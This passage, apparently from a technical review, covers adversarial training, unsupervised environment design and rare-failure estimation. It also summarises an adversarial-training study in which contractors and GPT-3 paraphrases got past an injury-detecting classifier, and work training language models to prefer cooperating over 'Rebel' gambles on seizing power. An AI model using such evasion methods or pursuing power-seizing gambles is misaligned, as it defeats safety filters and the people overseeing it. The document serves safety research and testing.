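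In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested adversarial training on a task where both assumptions hold, because people could write the difficult cases and judge them. They defined a high-stakes setting as one with an ordinary measure of performance and a type of catastrophic failure that must never happen in use. People can examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions that the system may later produce.

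As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used injuries in fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier rejected any continuation that injured a character. The failure to avoid was an injury that the classifier passed as safe. After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

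1. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those snippets, and the team kept the versions that still got through.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

The final classifier was harder to fool. Contractors' average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

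The classifier's performance on ordinary stories did not measurably change. In a random sample of about 100,000 snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and both the first and the final classifier missed two of them. With so few misses, the test could have detected only a large deterioration and could hardly have shown an improvement. Much of the reliability came from a very cautious threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. But at two misses per 100,000 snippets, the system would let through about 2,000 injuries in 100 million continuations.

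Redwood's researchers published a more critical assessment later in 2022. They had hoped to build a filter with no failures they could find, but judged that they had fallen well short, because random sampling still found failures and some of the remaining ones were egregious. They did not regard this as evidence against adversarial training in general, because poor choices in their training process might explain it.

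### Failures that nobody can write down

Attackers of this kind have to produce an actual input, and they can't produce some triggers, such as a news report from next year or proof that a system's overseers have lost control. To address this, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, built on Christiano's work to develop relaxed adversarial training. In this method, the adversary only has to describe a type of situation. An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is and how likely the system is to behave unacceptably in it, and training penalises the product of the two probabilities.

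In the mouse example, the adversary could propose "a maze with the cheese away from the corner" without building one. The overseer would then examine the network to see whether the mouse's route depends on where the cheese is. This works only if the overseer can predict behaviour from the network's internals, so the proposal replaces the problem of building scenarios with one of interpretability.

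Latent adversarial training needs neither a description nor an overseer. Split a network into its early layers f and its later layers g. For an input x with the correct output y, training minimises

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where δ is a disturbance to the network's internal activity and r limits its size. The disturbance may put the network into a state that some unknown input would cause, even if nobody can find that input. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that this usually made image and language models more robust to unfamiliar attacks than disturbing their inputs did.

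The method is better suited to preventing behaviour that is wrong in every situation than to teaching goals. Suppose the disturbance makes the mouse's network represent the cheese as being on the right when it is in the corner. The correct output for that maze is still "go to the corner", so the training teaches the mouse to disregard its information about the cheese. Some disturbances may also create states that no real input could produce, and learning to resist those is wasted effort.

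### From low stakes to very high stakes

Another option is to train in safe scenarios and measure how well the trained behavior generalizes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) did this for risk aversion in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill had proposed making AI systems averse to risking resources, so that a system with the wrong goals would prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating to a gamble on seizing power, which might limit the harm it does.

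The target is a utility function, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. Under this function, a coin flip for $100 is worth the same as a certain $38. Utility can never rise above 0, so a vast fortune adds almost no utility beyond what a moderate sum gives. Suppose a rebellion succeeds with probability q and brings unlimited wealth, while failure brings nothing. An agent with this utility function would value the rebellion the same as a certain payment of −100 × ln(1 − q), which is $69 if q is 50% and $230 if q is 90%. No affordable payment would satisfy an agent that maximised expected wealth.

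Developers can afford to train a system on real gambles only if the prizes are small, but the choice that matters could involve most of the world's resources. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark therefore limits training to prizes of up to $100 and tests models on sums up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, with a note asking them to treat these figures as quantities of real resources. In each test question, one option, labelled "Cooperate" in the analysis, offers a good chance of a moderate amount, and "Rebel" offers a smaller chance of an enormous one. These were the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, at the highest stakes:

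| Low-stakes training | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating risk-averse answers | 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options tie | 70% |
| Learning to prefer risk-averse answers to risk-neutral ones | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |

The learned behavior generalized widely, and similar effects appeared in other small models. But even the best versions chose to rebel about a third of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

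The 70% may also partly reflect the familiar wording of the questions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) kept the same kind of choice but changed the format. They placed the decision inside a longer piece of work, asked the model to act through a software tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or let it divide a budget freely. Versions of two Qwen models trained on low-stakes questions made the risk-averse choice only 46–57% of the time on average. Without a menu of options, they often answered in the style of their training examples and put the whole budget on the gamble. They had partly learned how to answer one type of question, which is a proxy goal much like the mouse's goal of reaching the corner.

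Dhoot and colleagues instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character, with sentences such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained a model to respond as it would if given that description. The training used varied, open-ended situations and none of the benchmark's menus. The best versions reached 90% and 95% on the reworded questions with the two Qwen models. On two Gemma models, however, the versions trained on benchmark questions did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model trained on the character description rejected gambles it should have accepted. Each of these results is for the best of twelve descriptions, so they somewhat overstate the method's performance. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended side effect.

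These tests all ask a model what it would choose, and a model that picks "Cooperate" has not given up a real chance to seize anything. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured leading models' risk attitudes with similar choices and warn that the answers may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. Their gambles also all had even odds, so none involved a small chance of an extreme outcome, the case that matters most here. Newer models tended to be closer to risk-neutral, with Claude Opus 5 as an exception, so developers who want risk-averse systems may have to train against the trend.

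## Measuring whether training improved robustness

Success rate during training does not show whether an agent is becoming more robust, because the UED algorithm keeps changing the scenarios. If the rate stays at 50%, the agent may have stopped learning, or it may be improving while the scenarios get harder at the same pace. Researchers therefore stop training and test the final policy on scenarios that the algorithm did not choose.

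### Four tests of a trained agent

A thorough evaluation has four tests, in this order:

1. **Random scenarios.** The agent plays a large number of new scenarios from the simulator's random sampler. The result is its average performance inside the scenario space.
2. **Held-out structured scenarios.** These follow designs that training did not use, such as a regular staircase. They show whether the agent's skills transfer.
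3. **The hardest solvable scenarios.** The researchers leave out impossible scenarios, find the fraction of the remaining random ones where this particular agent does worst, and measure its success there.
4. **Ordinary conditions.** A walking robot, for example, walks on flat ground. This shows whether it learned to handle rough terrain at the expense of basic walking.

Held-out scenarios lose their value if researchers use them to tune a method. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, guard against this by creating test problems only after an AI agent has finished designing its learning algorithm. They also distinguish between test tasks that their generator could have produced and tasks from fields it left out, which shows how far an improvement extends.

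### The mean over the worst quarter

Rutherford and colleagues introduced the usual summary of the hardest scenarios, conditional value at risk (CVaR), to UED. At the 25% level, CVaR is the mean success rate over the quarter of scenarios where the agent does worst. If p₁ is the lowest success rate among N scenarios, p₂ the next lowest and so on, then

CVaR₂₅ = (4/N) × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_{N/4}).

Using the same runs to pick the worst scenarios and to score them can make the CVaR estimate too low. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 0.5 in every scenario, so its CVaR is also 0.5. A researcher runs it four times in each scenario, picks the quarter of scenarios with the lowest scores and averages those scores. By chance, the agent fails all four runs in 1/16 of the scenarios and succeeds exactly once in another 4/16. The lowest-scoring quarter therefore consists of the 1/16 of scenarios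 with a score of 0 and a further 3/16 with a score of 0.25. Its mean is 0.1875, although all the scenarios are equally hard.

More tries reduce this selection error slowly. The result would be about 0.30 with ten tries per scenario and 0.44 with 100.

The error can also hide a difference between two agents. Suppose another agent always succeeds in 80% of scenarios and always fails in the other 20%. Its CVaR is 0.20, and the faulty calculation gets this right because the agent's result in each scenario never varies. The two agents then appear almost equally robust, at 0.19 and 0.20, although their true CVaRs are 0.5 and 0.2.

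The solution is to rank the scenarios on one batch of tries and score them on another. The researcher can then swap the batches and average the two results, which is called cross-fitting. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, simulated 2,000 scenarios with a true success rate of 0.5 and got an estimate of 0.49 this way. When scenarios differ in difficulty, a ranking based on a few tries will miss some of the hardest ones, so the cross-fitted success rate can be slightly too high.

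### A benchmark with five walking robots

Gilewicz and colleagues used these methods to compare fourteen ways of training five four-legged robots in simulation. The robots were W01-TEK, which their university built, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot. The team ran each training method five times on each robot, for 350 runs in total.

Eight numbers describe the terrain: the height and spacing of bumps, the slope, the height and width of stairs, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. A difficulty setting d shrinks a random terrain towards flat ground, so at d = 0.25, a 16° slope becomes 4° and a 4 cm stair becomes 1 cm. The robot's policy cannot see the terrain, and the robot succeeds if it travels a set distance without falling.

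The fourteen methods fall into five groups:

- Uniform randomisation draws terrain from the full range, and two control versions draw easier terrain.
- A hand-designed terrain curriculum adapts a method that is standard in legged robotics. It keeps 256 terrains and has 32 copies of the robot try each one. A terrain becomes one step harder if at least half of the copies succeed, and one step easier if they cover less than half the commanded distance on average.
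- Robust PLR replays random terrain with high positive value loss, and a variant uses learnability instead.
- ACCEL starts with easy terrain and edits it. Three variants change the edits, the score or both.
- PAIRED trains a generator and a second agent. Two variants add behaviour cloning, and another replaces the generator with ACCEL's edits.

Gilewicz and colleagues tested every policy on random terrain at difficulties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on a held-out suite of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks. These four test sets and five robots give 20 comparisons. The "top group" in each comparison is the method with the best average, plus any others that were not significantly worse.

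The table gives success rates for the main methods. The first number in each pair is for random terrain at d = 0.25 and the second is for the held-out suite.

| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot | Top groups, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 | 0 |
| Easy randomisation | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 | 4 |
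| Mixed randomisation | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 | 7 |
| Terrain curriculum | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 | 13 |
| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 | 0 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 | 5 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 | 11 |
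| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 | 1 |

No method was in every top group. The terrain curriculum was in 13 and ACCEL in 11, while robust PLR and uniform randomisation were in none. PAIRED was in only one, on Spot, where all fourteen methods were within 3.8 percentage points of one another.

The counts are a rough guide, because it is harder to show that a method is significantly worse when its results vary widely. On W01-TEK at d = 0.25, PAIRED with two-way cloning was in the top group with a mean of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, while easy randomisation was excluded with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Gilewicz and colleagues also did not correct for the 260 significance tests behind the counts, so some exclusions are probably due to chance.

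On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that led on random terrain at d = 0.25 did not lead on the held-out suite. Some of these changes in the lead are within the noise. On Barkour, for example, robust PLR with learnability led the held-out suite, but the terrain curriculum was not significantly worse. The difference is clearer on Go1, where easy randomisation matched the terrain curriculum on random terrain but scored 7.2 points lower on the held-out suite, so testing on random terrain alone would have hidden the gap.

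The held-out suite mixes scenarios from inside and outside the scenario space. Upward stairs in training were at most 5 cm high and gaps at most 6 cm wide, but the suite includes 8 cm stairs and 20 cm trenches. About a quarter of its 28 combinations of terrain type and strength exceed the training range. Averages over the suite therefore do not show whether a method improved on unfamiliar arrangements, more extreme obstacles or both.

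The worst-quarter results (CVaR) mostly agreed with the averages. On every robot except Spot, all the methods in the top group for CVaR were also in the top group for average success. On W01-TEK, mixed randomisation scored 90.3% on its worst quarter, about the same as its 89.9% average. It succeeded in 91.9% of attempts on flat ground, so most of its failures at this difficulty probably had little to do with the terrain. At full difficulty, it averaged 42.2% overall and 22.6% on its worst quarter.

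Tests on flat ground also showed which agents had never learned to walk properly. PAIRED with two-way cloning succeeded in only 0.5% of flat-ground attempts on Go2, so its failures on rough terrain don't measure its robustness. A low score does not always mean poor walking, however, because some test commands make the robot turn so much that even a perfect walker would not end up far enough away to succeed. This limits success to roughly 70% on Go1 and Go2.

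### Better scenarios or just easier ones

Unlike uniform randomisation, ACCEL starts with easy terrain and uses scores to choose what to replay and edit. Comparing the two cannot show which difference matters, so Gilewicz and colleagues included two controls that make training easier without scoring anything. Easy randomisation always uses difficulty d = 0.1, where ACCEL starts. Mixed randomisation draws d uniformly between 0 and 1 for each terrain.

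On Go1 at d = 0.25, ACCEL beat uniform randomisation by 19 points, but easy randomisation beat uniform randomisation by 27 points. Easy terrain was therefore enough to explain ACCEL's lead in this test, and editing added no measurable benefit.

Choosing scenarios carefully mattered more on the held-out suite, where easy randomisation was never in a top group. On Barkour, the success rate was 22.3% with uniform randomisation, 34.2% with mixed randomisation and 42.8% with the terrain curriculum. The easier mix therefore accounts for a little over half of the curriculum's lead over uniform randomisation on Barkour, and nearly four-fifths of it on Go1.

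Robust PLR isolates the effect of replay better, because it draws new terrain from the same distribution as uniform randomisation. At d = 0.25, it significantly improved success on Go1 (by 11 points) and Barkour (by 13), but made no significant difference on the other three robots. Replay can therefore help without an easy start, but in this benchmark the range of difficulty usually mattered more.

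The d = 0.25 test favours agents that trained on easy terrain, since its scenarios are closer to what they trained on. However, the same pattern appeared on Go1 at full difficulty. Uniform randomisation, which trains on the test distribution, solved 3.9%, compared with 13.2% for easy randomisation and 19.1% for the terrain curriculum. An agent that nearly always falls gets little useful experience from hard terrain, even if the test uses the same terrain.

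### Limits of the robot benchmark

Gilewicz and colleagues set the terrain ranges using W01-TEK. Full-difficulty terrain was mostly too hard for the other four robots, which put methods that draw from the full range at a disadvantage. Uniform randomisation and robust PLR might have done better with ranges tuned to each robot. On W01-TEK, uniform randomisation was only 6.7 points behind the best method at d = 0.25.

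The benchmark used one learning algorithm and one training budget per robot. Agents on Go1 and Barkour were still improving when training ended, so their rankings could change with longer runs. The learnability method only approximated Sampling for Learnability, because it used PLR's buffer.

There is no simple way to check whether a robot could cross a given terrain. For the full-difficulty tests, Gilewicz and colleagues also reported results on a "solvable" subset, meaning terrain that at least one of the 70 trained policies for that robot crossed at least once. They used one batch of attempts to identify these terrains and another to score the policies on them. On Go2, this restriction raised ACCEL's success rate from 4.4% to 8.6%, which implies that no policy crossed about half of the terrains. Some of those terrains may be impossible, but others may expose a weakness that every method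 shares, and the restricted score excludes both kinds.

### How strong random training can be

Uniform randomisation did much better in an earlier comparison on mazes. *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024) reimplemented the main UED methods in a fast common library and trained each for about 246 million simulation steps, with the same network and shared settings. It found randomisation competitive with the best methods.

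On a standard set of test mazes, agents trained on mazes with up to 60 walls succeeded in 69% of attempts with randomisation, 72% with PLR and 66% with robust PLR. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations between runs, which were 5 to 9 points. ACCEL also reached 72%, but under an older counting rule that allows it more simulation. With a limit of 25 walls, the averages were 54% for randomisation, 47% for PLR and 46% for robust PLR. Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite order with the same limit.

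The quality of the baseline may be part of the explanation. In two older code libraries, agents trained with randomisation had solve rates of only 55% and 62% on the same type of test. Coward and colleagues point out a possible flaw in treating randomisation like PLR, which runs each batch of scenarios for a fixed number of steps before moving on. This cuts short unfinished episodes, which are likely to be the long ones. Their version of randomisation lets unfinished episodes continue into the next batch, but they did not test how much this change contributed.

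The maze and robot results are compatible. Random mazes with up to 60 walls include many that a beginner can solve, while random terrain at full difficulty was too hard for most of the robots. When Gilewicz and colleagues included easier terrain, randomisation was in the top group for random terrain on four of the five robots. A fair baseline therefore needs a sensible range of difficulty as well as correct code.

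A hand-designed curriculum also outperformed ordinary training in a longer comparison on Craftax, the survival game used in the DiCode experiments. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rules to choose which skill to practise, adjust its difficulty and start the agent from progress it has already made. After 2 billion steps, three runs had an average return of 46.7, compared with 41.9 for ordinary training and the 48.55 published for DiCode. The rules rely on human knowledge of the game's recipes and floors, so the result doesn't show what an algorithm could discover alone.

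In the same paper, agents trained with two versions of a language-model curriculum had average returns of 43.9 and 44.0 over the last ten checkpoints (saved copies of the agent). But agents trained with one version defeated a type of underground warrior in 15.1% of episodes, compared with 1.6% for the other. A developer who cared about that rare skill could not have chosen between the two versions by average return.

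### Counting the full cost of training

Replay methods run the agent in new scenarios just to score them, and PAIRED trains a second agent. A comparison that doesn't count this extra computation can favour these methods.

The 246 million steps in the maze comparison correspond to 30,000 policy updates, each using 256 steps from 32 parallel simulations. If robust PLR spends half of those steps on scoring, it makes only 15,000 updates. "Equal training" can therefore mean the same number of steps or the same number of updates, and the two comparisons measure different things.

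Coward and colleagues count every step the agents take, including those in scoring runs and those of PAIRED's second agent, the antagonist, but not the steps of the generator that builds the mazes. Earlier libraries counted only the protagonist's steps for PAIRED and treated one round of replay and one round of editing in ACCEL as a single update.

Gilewicz and colleagues charged replay methods for scoring but did not charge PAIRED for its antagonist. These were the costs of one run on Go1:

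| Method | Simulated steps (millions) | Steps used to train the main agent (millions) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Robust PLR | 1,000 | 797 | 0.7 |
| ACCEL | 1,000 | 786 | 0.7 |
| PAIRED | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

PAIRED's poor results are more convincing because it used twice as much simulation as the other methods. ACCEL did well despite training on about a fifth less experience than randomisation did.

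A developer with a slow simulator should compare methods after the same number of simulated steps. If simulation is fast but updating the policy is slow, comparing methods after the same total computing time is more informative, as Rutherford and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

The measured benefit of a curriculum also depends on the training budget, so a result at one budget can understate or overstate the benefit at another. In the Craftax comparison, the hand-designed curriculum led ordinary training by 2.1 points after about 1 billion steps and by 4.8 after 2 billion. These figures exclude the time people spend designing a curriculum or tuning its settings.

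### Checks for a claimed improvement

A reader can check a claim that a UED method made an agent more robust in several ways:

- **Look for a random baseline with the same easy start.** Its difficulty range should have received as much tuning as the new method.
- **Add up all the simulation.** The total should include scoring runs and every agent that took part in training, and the gain should preferably hold at more than one budget.
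- **Look at individual runs.** Four runs at 90% and one at 0% average 72%, which describes none of them.
- **Check how the researchers measured the worst cases.** They should have ranked and scored scenarios on separate tries, and explained what they did with scenarios that no method solved.
- **Find out what "held-out" means.** The report should say whether the scenarios were outside the scenario space and whether anyone used them for tuning.
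- **Compare the methods scenario by scenario.** A higher average can hide a group of scenarios where the new method is worse. Some differences will be chance: two identical policies that succeed half the time would differ by about 9 points per scenario after 40 tries each.
- **Check ordinary performance and the skills that matter most.** An average can rise while a rare but important skill disappears.
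- **Compare the size of the test with the rarity of the failure.** A good worst-quarter score is almost no evidence about failures too rare to appear in the test set.

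## Finding rare failures and estimating their frequency

Once a policy is trained and fixed, a developer can ask whether it can fail and how often it will fail in use. Finding a single failure through a search is enough to show that it can fail. But a search that produces 50 crashes in 100 attempts does not give the probability of a crash in use, because the search is designed to select scenarios that are likely to end in a crash.

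### Why direct testing is slow

The direct way to answer both questions is to run the agent in scenarios that come up as often in the test as they do in use. If the agent fails with probability p per run, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in a million, a tester needs enough runs that an agent failing exactly once in a million would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

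n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million.

A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs. At a minute per run, 3 million runs take nearly six years on one simulator, and the tester has to start again if the policy changes.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not deploy a car that crashes more often than once per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that its car is safer than that, it would need about 300 million crash-free miles. Testers of language models face the same problem with rare harmful outputs.

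### Searching for the most likely failure

Finding a failure is often too easy, because an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane too late for any automated driver to avoid a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure. The method needs a simulator that contains the system under test and its surroundings, and a model of how likely each disturbance is. A disturbance is anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step.

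The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop with four steps:

1. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance.
2. The simulator applies it and lets the system respond.
3. The simulator returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The algorithm receives a reward, which it uses to choose better disturbances later.

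The reward at each step is log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ. If the run ends in a failure, the algorithm also receives a constant, which is usually 0 according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). Otherwise, it receives −d, where d is the distance by which the run missed a failure. This penalty lets the algorithm learn before it has found any failures. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely.

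For example, suppose a run has ten steps and an ordinary disturbance has a probability of 0.9:

| Path | Sum of log probabilities | Miss distance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One severe sensor error (0.001), nine ordinary steps | −7.9 | Crash | −7.9 |
| Four moderate errors (0.1 each), six ordinary steps | −9.8 | Crash | −9.8 |
| Ten ordinary steps | −1.1 | 3 m | −4.1 |

The crash with the single severe error is about seven times as likely as the other crash. But the harmless run gets the highest reward, so an algorithm using only these terms would favor that run. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a version of the reward with a constant penalty for runs that do not end in failure. A penalty of 100 would lower the harmless run's reward far below that of either crash.

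Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences and devotes most of its runs to branches that have scored well or have rarely been tried. One version needs only control of the simulator's random-number generator, so a tester can use it on software whose internal state is hidden. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

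Lee and colleagues applied their method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of possible collisions. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for the most likely near mid-air collisions and reported what they found to the development team.

A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe. Formal verification can prove that a mathematical model of a system never fails, but it is hard to apply to large systems and often requires a simplified model. Finding the most likely failure is also not enough to estimate the failure rate, because many less likely failures can add up to a higher total. If one path to a crash has a probability of 1 in a million, and 10,000 other paths each have a probability of 1 in 100 million, a search for the most likely failure will return the first path,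 although the others together cause 100 times as many crashes.

### Estimating frequency with importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rare cases more often than they occur and then weights each result to recover the true frequency. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test. After n runs, the estimated failure rate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] Cᵢ,

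where Cᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that one hazard occurs once in a million runs and always causes a failure, and that the agent never fails otherwise. The tester builds a sampler that produces this hazard in 10% of runs, so each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. In 1,000 runs, the tester should see about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000, or 1 in a million. The relative standard error is

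√(0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1)) ≈ 9.5%.

Direct sampling would need about 111 million runs to be equally precise. The whole of this saving comes from knowing where to look.

Now suppose a second hazard occurs five times in a million runs, but the sampler never produces it. The true failure rate is 6 in a million, but the estimate will still be about 1 in a million with the same 9.5% error, so the mistake is not visible in the results. The estimate is unbiased only if the sampler gives some probability to every scenario that can both occur and cause a failure.

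Even a sampler that meets this condition can give misleading estimates. If it produces the second hazard once in a million runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. If a test does include it, the weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 5,000 in a million. The average over a huge number of tests would be correct, but almost every test would give too low a figure.

A common precaution is to draw some scenarios at their natural frequencies. If these make up 10% of the test, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure with a high natural frequency distorts the estimate less. But this does little to find the second hazard, because 100 natural draws have only a 0.05% chance of including it. The natural frequencies also have to be right. If the first hazard is twice as common as the tester believes, the estimate will be half the true rate.

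### Learning where to look from weaker agents

Building a good sampler is hard because the tester does not know in advance which scenarios cause failures. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability that an agent would fail from a given starting condition. One of their agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in only about one of every 110,000 episodes, so recording its falls would have produced very few examples.

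They trained the predictor on results from earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. Training had already produced these results, so no extra runs were needed. The predictor's inputs were the starting condition, how far training had progressed and, for some agents, how much randomness the agent was using to explore.

If an early version of the agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one but from the same starting positions, the predictor has 1,000 times as many failures to learn from. It may then overestimate how often the final agent fails, but this matters little if it overestimates by the same factor for every position, because both the search and the risk estimate depend on the relative sizes of the predictions.

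To find a failure, the method draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, runs the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Uesato and colleagues compared it with random testing on five humanoid agents and five agents driving a simulated car around randomly generated tracks. These were the median numbers of episodes needed to find one failure:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
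|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and about 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes, more than a typical humanoid agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of seeing that agent fall once. Replaying the starting conditions that had caused falls during training was a simpler alternative, but it took a median of about 10,000 episodes.

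The predictor can also guide importance sampling. If f(x) is the true probability of failure from starting condition x, the sampler that gives the least noisy estimate is

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x).

A condition with 10,000 times the risk of another should therefore appear 100 times as often relative to its natural frequency. The method samples conditions at their natural frequency and accepts each with probability √f(x), using the predicted failure probability in place of the true f(x). As long as the predictions are never zero where failure is possible, errors in the predictor make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. Uesato and colleagues report that this cut the time needed to estimate failure rates from days to minutes or hours.

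The approach's main assumption is that the final agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors. The paper acknowledges that the approach is not enough when the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. The mouse that runs to the corner instead of the cheese may be an example, because it gets lost early in training but later navigates skilfully to the wrong place. A predictor that learned mainly from the early failures would direct the test towards confusing mazes instead of mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

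### Testing automated cars among simulated traffic

Uesato and colleagues control only how each episode starts. On a road, danger also depends on what other drivers do from moment to moment, and altering their behaviour at many steps makes importance sampling unreliable. Each run's weight is then the product of the weights for its altered steps. If each step's weight is independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the product averages 1, but its variance after k steps is 1.25ᵏ − 1, which is about 0.6 for two steps and 70,000 for fifty. With fifty altered steps, a few runs with very large weights would determine the estimate.

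The simulated environment NADE applies importance sampling only to selected vehicles, while the others follow a model of natural traffic. Dense reinforcement learning (Feng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) extends this idea, according to *AuthSim* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It trains a neural network to control background vehicles so that they create dangerous situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning is slow here because nearly every moment of a drive is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning removes the states that are not safety-critical and connects the remaining ones. If only 10 of 10,000 recorded moments are critical, the network learns from those 10 without the noise from the rest.

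Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, a test that normally takes 100 million miles would take between 1,000 and 100,000 miles.

Such a speed-up is useful only if dangerous manoeuvres are as frequent in the model of natural traffic as they are on real roads, because the weights depend on those frequencies. The rule for removing uneventful moments must also keep any that lead to crashes. For example, a rule based on the distance to the nearest car could discard the moment when a driver several cars ahead begins to brake.

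### Mapping many different weaknesses

A search for the worst or most likely failure can return the same weakness repeatedly. Samvelyan's thesis describes MADRID, a method that looks for many different weaknesses in a trained agent. He used it on TiZero, a strong agent that plays simulated football (soccer).

MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It also has a set of reference policies, which are other agents that can play the same game. For every combination of a cell and a reference policy, it keeps the scenario with the highest estimated regret found so far. Like PAIRED, it estimates regret by comparing two agents, in this case the reference policy and TiZero. The search repeats these steps:

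1. It picks a stored scenario and makes a small random change, for example to the position of a player or the ball.
2. TiZero and the reference policy each play from the new position.
3. MADRID estimates TiZero's regret.
4. If the regret is higher than that of the scenario stored in the matching cell, the new scenario replaces it.

A high-regret scenario near one goal cannot replace one from midfield, so the archive shows where on the field TiZero plays worse than it could. One of these weaknesses involved the offside rule.

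Like PAIRED's regret estimate, the map misses weaknesses that both agents share. It also does not give a failure rate, because each cell has one place in the archive regardless of how much of a match the ball spends there. To estimate a rate, a tester would need to know how often each kind of position arises in real matches.

### Keeping driving scenarios plausible and avoidable

Methods that search for crashes often create traffic that no real driver would meet or could survive. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies of unusual driving situations, lists scenario realism among the limitations that researchers discuss. A useful crash scenario should be plausible, meaning that real road users behave that way, and avoidable, meaning that a better driver could have prevented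 the crash. A scenario can have either property without the other. When a truck loses a wheel at close range, the scenario is plausible, but the crash may be unavoidable. A driver could avoid a car that zigzags slowly across an empty road, but that behavior is implausible.

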